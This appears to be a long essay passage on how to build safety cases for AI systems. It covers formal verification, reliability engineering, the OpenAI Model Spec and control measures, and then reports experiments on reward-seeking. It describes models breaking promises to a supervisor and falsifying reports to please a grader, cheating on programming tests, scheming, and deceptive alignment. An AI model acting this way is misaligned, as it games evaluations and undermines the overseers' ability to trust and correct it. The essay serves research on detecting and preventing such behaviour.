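Hatfield-Dodds calls guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" in his comment on Ammann's reply, but says he would love to see a demonstration project and perhaps lose his bet. ARIA has a candidate in the formally verified firewall that Dalrymple suggested. It would protect connections between two points over the open internet, such as those that power grids and water systems now use instead of dedicated wires. ARIA's programme runs until the end of 2027.

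For the test to be fair, the developers would publish the world model, the specification and their value of ε before it began. Attackers with the best available AI would then spend several months trying to break the firewall or any assumption behind it. Referees would count every time the world model was wrong, even if no harm followed, because such errors should be much more common than break-ins and counting them would test ε directly. The firewall would also have to let nearly all legitimate traffic through, since one that blocks everything is safe but useless.

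Hatfield-Dodds's objection would have proved right in practice if the attackers got in through something the model left out, such as a stolen password or a weak signature scheme, while the proof remained valid. If the firewall held and the errors stayed within the forecast, he would have lost his bet, but only for software designed for verification.

Testing a firewall would reveal little about systems that work among people. To test those, developers could move a robot they had verified in one warehouse to another with different workers and routines, without changing its world model. If the forecast error rate held there too, that would be good evidence that sets of possible behaviour can be both true and useful.

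The booking agent would be a much harder test. Its developers would have to publish a set of possible website behaviours that included anything an attacker could make a website do, yet was narrow enough that the agent could still book a room. Most of what the agent reads is natural language, which Ammann considers too open for a formal definition of safety.

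## Can understanding the AI make up for an unknown environment?

A developer who can't list what websites might do to a booking agent could instead try to show that the agent will act well whatever they do. The safety case would then rest on the agent's dispositions, its lasting tendencies to act in certain ways, such as asking the user before sending passport details to an unfamiliar site. Employers rely on dispositions when they send someone to open an office in a country new to the company. They can't predict the problems, so they choose someone who has been honest and careful elsewhere. But employers have long experience of how far people's conduct carries over from one job to another, and nobody has comparable experience of AI agents.

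In the risk formula, dispositions affect P(harm given not A), the chance of harm when an environmental assumption is false. If the developer can't show that P(not A) is small, the safety case depends mostly on this quantity. Write D for the statement that the agent has the disposition its developer claims. Then

P(harm given not A) ≤ P(harm given not A and D) + P(not D given not A).

Suppose an agent with the claimed disposition, D, would cause serious harm on one in a million unfamiliar trips, but there is a 1% chance that the agent lacks D. The bound is then just over 1%, almost all of it from doubt about D. Tests usually provide evidence that D holds in familiar conditions, but the formula depends on whether D holds in unfamiliar ones.

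### Byrnes's argument from high-reliability engineering

In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes (2026) explains why the safety of advanced AI might have to depend on understanding the AI itself. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who previously worked as a physicist at an engineering firm, where his colleagues built equipment for the Parker Solar Probe, but he doesn't consider himself an expert on high-reliability engineering.

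Engineers whose product has to work the first time need to know exactly what it should do and what conditions it will face. They also need a model that derives the product's performance from the properties of its parts. They compare test measurements with this model, because a device can pass a test even when the measurements show that the model has left something out.

Byrnes then considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He imagines an AGI that founds and runs a company by itself, as Jeff Bezos founded Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have written a specification for Amazon's cloud computing business, because no such business existed. The AGI would likewise be valuable because it would do things nobody had thought of, so its developers can't specify its task. They can't specify its environment either, because the world may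 be very different by then, partly because of other AIs.

The remaining option is a deep model of the system. Developers can test an AGI only in conditions where failure is safe, and those conditions differ greatly from a world in which it could gain power that nobody can take back. To apply test results to that world, they would have to understand why the AI behaves as it does. Byrnes suggests that the specification and the tests would have to cover the AI's motivation or disposition instead of its individual actions. He writes "I don't know!" about how to do this and adds that the field is nowhere close. He also doubts that AI companies have the culture, the time or even the desire for this kind of engineering.

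One objection is that AI improves gradually, so developers can learn from each version before they release the next. Byrnes replies that someone who fears a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere gains nothing by testing a weapon a tenth as powerful and working upwards. The comparison suits harms that appear suddenly above some threshold, but is less convincing for harms that grow steadily, because smaller failures give some warning of them.

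### How far written specifications reach

Byrnes was responding partly to Joshua Achiam, who was OpenAI's head of mission alignment when the essay appeared. In 2021 Achiam called the rejection of safety practices from other fields one of the dumbest mistakes a group of smart people had ever made. The following year he urged researchers to "actually write a damn specification", by which he meant hundreds of pages of specific behaviours and error tolerances for each area of use.

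A specification could also list what an AI must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes objects that a capable AI trained to obey the letter of such a list will find loopholes, however long the list is. If the developers want it to obey the spirit, he sees no advantage in 300 pages over the single rule "Don't do bad things", because nobody knows how to make an AI reliably follow the spirit of either. This underrates long specifications. Even if they don't make an AI easier to align, testers can use them to decide what to check, and outsiders can dispute specific rules. For example, a long specification can state whether a booking agent may accept a paid membership to get a cheaper fare, which "Don't do bad things" leaves unclear.

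OpenAI has since written a document much like the one Achiam wanted, the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls "our formal framework for model behavior". OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The new version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also drops much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

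The revision is some evidence for Byrnes's view, since a company with long experience of writing specifications now relies more on judgement in cases the instructions don't cover. But OpenAI still uses rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The absolute prohibitions are unchanged, and the new version adds several pages on how a model should use context.

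The Model Spec also gives guidance on judgement. A model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases its users didn't foresee, but one that decides what people "really" want takes the decision away from them. If a user is about to send an angry email, for example, the model can point out that they may regret it, but shouldn't act as if they had already changed their mind. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. This is a serious weakness if the examples are meant to prepare a model for unfamiliar situations, because an example in which all five values favour the same answer can't show which should prevail when they conflict.

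Under the Spec, models should treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. If models did this consistently, their behaviour in tests would be a better guide to their behaviour in use. However, a specification describes the disposition a developer wants, and the developer still has to show that the model has it. OpenAI has said that its models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

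### Narrow tasks, redundancy and physical limits

A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests starting with very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as a 99.99% success rate on certain kinds of hacks in a single response from a language model. Byrnes compares this to a plan for safe cars that covers only a dry, warm, indoor track at under 10 km/h. A car that is 99.99% reliable there might hardly work at all at high speed in cold rain. He calls a system reliable if it does a specific thing in a specific situation, and robust if it keeps working when the situation changes. He thinks language models are much more reliable than robust, since nobody has yet made one that resists every jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training).

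The reply is right about AI that will have to work outside a controlled environment. It applies less to narrow uses where operators can keep the AI within one, as Utah does by restricting its AI prescriber to a short list of acne treatments.

Another commenter proposes redundancy. If 99.9% of AIs behave well, developers face the familiar problem of building a reliable system from unreliable parts. Suppose one AI takes a harmful action in 1,000 of a million tasks, and a second AI checks its work and misses one harmful action in 1,000. If their errors are independent, one harmful action gets through. If a tenth of the harmful actions come from a fault that both AIs share, about 101 get through. Redundancy still requires some understanding of the AIs, because the developer has to know how often they fail for the same reason.

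Another proposal is to control an AGI through physical quantities. Nobody can predict everything an AGI would do, but engineers know how to measure and limit the computing power and electricity it needs. They could build a switch that cuts the power to a data centre and has no connection to any network. The switch would be far simpler than the AI, so they could make it very reliable.

Limiting or cutting off an AI's electricity is a form of control, and it is useful against an AI that needs a lot of computing power to do harm. But sending a thousand passport numbers to a criminal takes almost no electricity, so a limit on power wouldn't prevent it. Cutting off the power also helps only if somebody notices the danger in time and the AI isn't also running elsewhere.

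### Upstream and downstream safety

Safety engineers generally start from the place where people will use a system. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this downstream safety. A humanoid robot in a care home must limit its force when touching frail people. The same robot in a factory mainly endangers maintenance staff, and the best protection may be switching off its autonomy before they begin work. Upstream safety concerns the model itself, whatever its use, such as whether it can evade human control or help someone build a weapon. AI companies have mostly worked on upstream safety, by testing models for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards.

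Upstream results are hard to interpret without a context. McDermid and colleagues note that some evaluations report success rates in the tens of percent for jailbreaks, while safety engineers often aim for at most one unsafe failure in a million operations. They add that whether such a model is unacceptable depends on its use. Suppose jailbreaks work 20% of the time, one request in 100,000 is an attempt, and safeguards outside the model stop half of the harmful results. The rate of harm is then

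0.00001 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.000001,

or one request in a million. Upstream tests supply only the 20%.

McDermid and colleagues want upstream research to give downstream engineers a list of the ways models tend to go wrong, which they call "deviation classes". Distribution shift would be one of them. Engineers moving a driverless car from France to Germany would turn this class into specific questions, such as whether the road signs are the same size, because size affects how far away the car can detect them. This approach needs two known environments to compare. The developers of an agent for the open internet can describe the conditions in which they tested it, but not the ones it will meet.

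AI researchers have proposed four kinds of argument for the safety of an advanced model: that it is unable to cause a catastrophe, that existing controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy, or that a credible AI adviser judges it safe. Only the argument from trustworthiness depends on the model's dispositions, because it accepts that the model could cause a catastrophe but claims that it won't. McDermid and colleagues are most doubtful about AI advisers, since two models trained on the same data are likely to have similar limitations.

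### The BIG argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) combines upstream and downstream evidence in a single safety case. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The top-level argument is an ethical one about who benefits from the system and who bears its risks. An argument about the whole system, inside and outside its operating context, supports the ethical argument, and arguments about the AI models come below that. A model built for one purpose needs evidence about that purpose, while a general-purpose model needs evidence about its capabilities and safeguards.

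An AI that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how the levels connect. Doctors know that a sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient. Researchers found that the AI recommended a large change in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made one in only 3% of the same cases. They then penalized such changes during training and gave the AI information about the relative change in dose, which reduced the AI's figure to 8%.

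The engineers were able to change a disposition of the AI and measure the result because doctors had already identified the danger. The improved AI still recommended large changes nearly three times as often as the clinicians did. The test used the same patient cases, so it doesn't show what the AI would do in a hospital with different patients.

Habli and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour is worrying in any context, such as hiding a capability during tests or undermining human oversight. They want developers to establish with high confidence that a model doesn't do these things, then assess the remaining risks as soon as they know where people will use it. This order makes sense for a hospital system. If an agent's use remains open, however, developers may never finish assessing the context, and the safety case has to depend much more on evidence about the model. Habli and colleagues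 say that research on safety arguments for such models is at an early stage and hasn't yet been independently scrutinised.

### The critique of alignment safety cases

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI alignment researchers, who have begun to write safety cases for the most capable models, have borrowed the term but left out much of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and update it until the system is retired. Alignment safety cases mostly justify a finished model on the grounds that tests found nothing seriously wrong with it.

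They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the risk, not merely because aircraft didn't crash during testing. The tests confirm some of those decisions. A safety case for an AI model should likewise cover the choice of training data, the training methods, the safeguards at release and the monitoring afterwards.

Feakins and colleagues illustrate this by outlining a safety case for two hazards. One is a model that helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing a different aim. For the weapons hazard, developers could remove some of the relevant material from the training data, train the model to refuse requests for such help, add further safeguards and record the remaining risk.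 A named person or organisation would then have to decide whether to accept that risk.

A complete record of every training decision would be a clear improvement for weapons, because developers have a fair idea of how the training data leads to the capability. Deceptive alignment is harder to address this way. The comparison with aircraft assumes that engineers know how a design decision affects the finished engine, and Byrnes thinks that kind of deep model is missing for AI. The record would help investigators after an accident, but they couldn't use it to determine which disposition the training decisions produced.

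Safety engineers don't always agree about which methods to borrow. McDermid, Habli and colleagues see considerable merit in having critics present regulators with a "risk case" against a system, alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues, again including Habli, object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have already reviewed and rejected risk cases.

### What experiments show about reward-seeking

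Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually an automatic program, scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what its developers intend, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which is called reward-seeking. Both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

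Ordinary tests therefore can't distinguish them. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the tests = odds before × P(pass given reward-seeking) / P(pass given intended disposition),

where the odds are those of reward-seeking against the intended disposition. If both kinds of model would pass every test, the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change, however many tests the model passes.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research created a test in which the two kinds of model should behave differently. They made two copies of a model and trained them further on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped what the grader rewards and what the leadership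 wants. None of the documents showed an AI acting on this information, so the model couldn't imitate an example.

The researchers then gave each copy a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It had to choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. They tested an early and a late version from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, neither of which had received safety training.

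| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues measure such differences in log-odds. For rates p₁ and p₂, the gap is

ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)).

This comes to about 0.75 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one, which means that swapping the documents roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by about 68 later. The late version had already broken its promise about as often before it received any documents, so the documents didn't create the behaviour. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

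The team also checked harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the tendency to side with the grader rose during training. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and an invented European law. This makes it less likely that later versions simply learned more from any document.

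To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known party, and in most cases the method identified the right one. It worked less well with a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. They also examined models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. In one set of tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in another.

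This is strong evidence that training can produce a disposition that ordinary tests don't reveal. It doesn't show how common reward-seeking is in the models people use, since the trend comes from a single training run without safety training. Most of the tasks were short, and the documents may have changed the models in other ways. A result of zero would also be hard to interpret. The researchers had to adjust the method extensively before it worked, so a model might show no effect either because it isn't reward-seeking or because the documents had little influence on it.

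Feakins and colleagues cite a safety training method from OpenAI and Apollo that cut the measured rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing unintended aims, from over 10% to under 1%. But Højmark and colleagues point to earlier work in which such training generalised significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. The rate may therefore be higher outside the tested conditions.

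Researchers can also look inside a model. Højmark and colleagues describe results that Anthropic published for two of its Claude models. In about 5% of the training episodes sampled from Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found internal signs of awareness of a grader, even where the instructions didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. When researchers suppressed the internal pattern that represents the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This shows that the pattern affects the model's behaviour and doesn't just correlate with it. But researchers still can't use such findings to calculate how often the model will break a promise in an untested situation.

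### What result would justify extrapolation

Parker's engineers could extrapolate because they predicted temperatures before measuring them, and because the physical laws behind the predictions also applied closer to the Sun. An equivalent theory for AI would use a model's internal workings and training to predict how it will behave in new kinds of conditions. The theory would have to predict specific rates, such as 87% in one condition and 9% in another, because many wrong theories could predict that a model will usually pass.

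To test this fairly, an outside team would first train several copies of a model, giving some a harmful disposition that appears only in certain conditions. Without being told which copies were harmful, the developers would have to identify them by examining the models' internals, and publish a forecast of how often and in which conditions each copy would misbehave. The outside team would then run the copies in conditions unlike any the developers had used to build their theory, such as tasks lasting weeks instead of minutes, or tasks with no sign that anyone was grading the work.

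Successful forecasts would not be enough without an explanation of why they succeeded. If the forecasts held in 30 independently chosen kinds of condition, the 95% upper bound on the share of conditions where they fail would be almost 10%. Running a million tasks in each condition wouldn't lower that bound, because each kind of condition counts as one trial. The bound would also apply only to conditions drawn from the same range as the 30. The developers would also need to identify the internal cause of the behaviour, show that changing it alters the behaviour by the amount they predicted, and check that the same cause is at work when people use the model. If the model keeps learning after release, the theory would also have to predict how its dispositions will change.

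How far developers could extrapolate would depend on how fast the forecast errors grow as tasks get longer. Suppose forecasts of the rate of broken promises are wrong by 0.1 percentage points for tasks lasting a day, 0.2 for a week and 0.4 for a month. Developers would then have reason to try somewhat longer tasks, with a margin for error, where mistakes could be corrected. If the error jumped to 20 points at a month, the theory would be missing something important, and developers would have no basis for claims about a year. They would need a far more accurate theory for an AI that could do irreversible harm, since an error of 0.1 percentage points is already one broken promise in 1,000.
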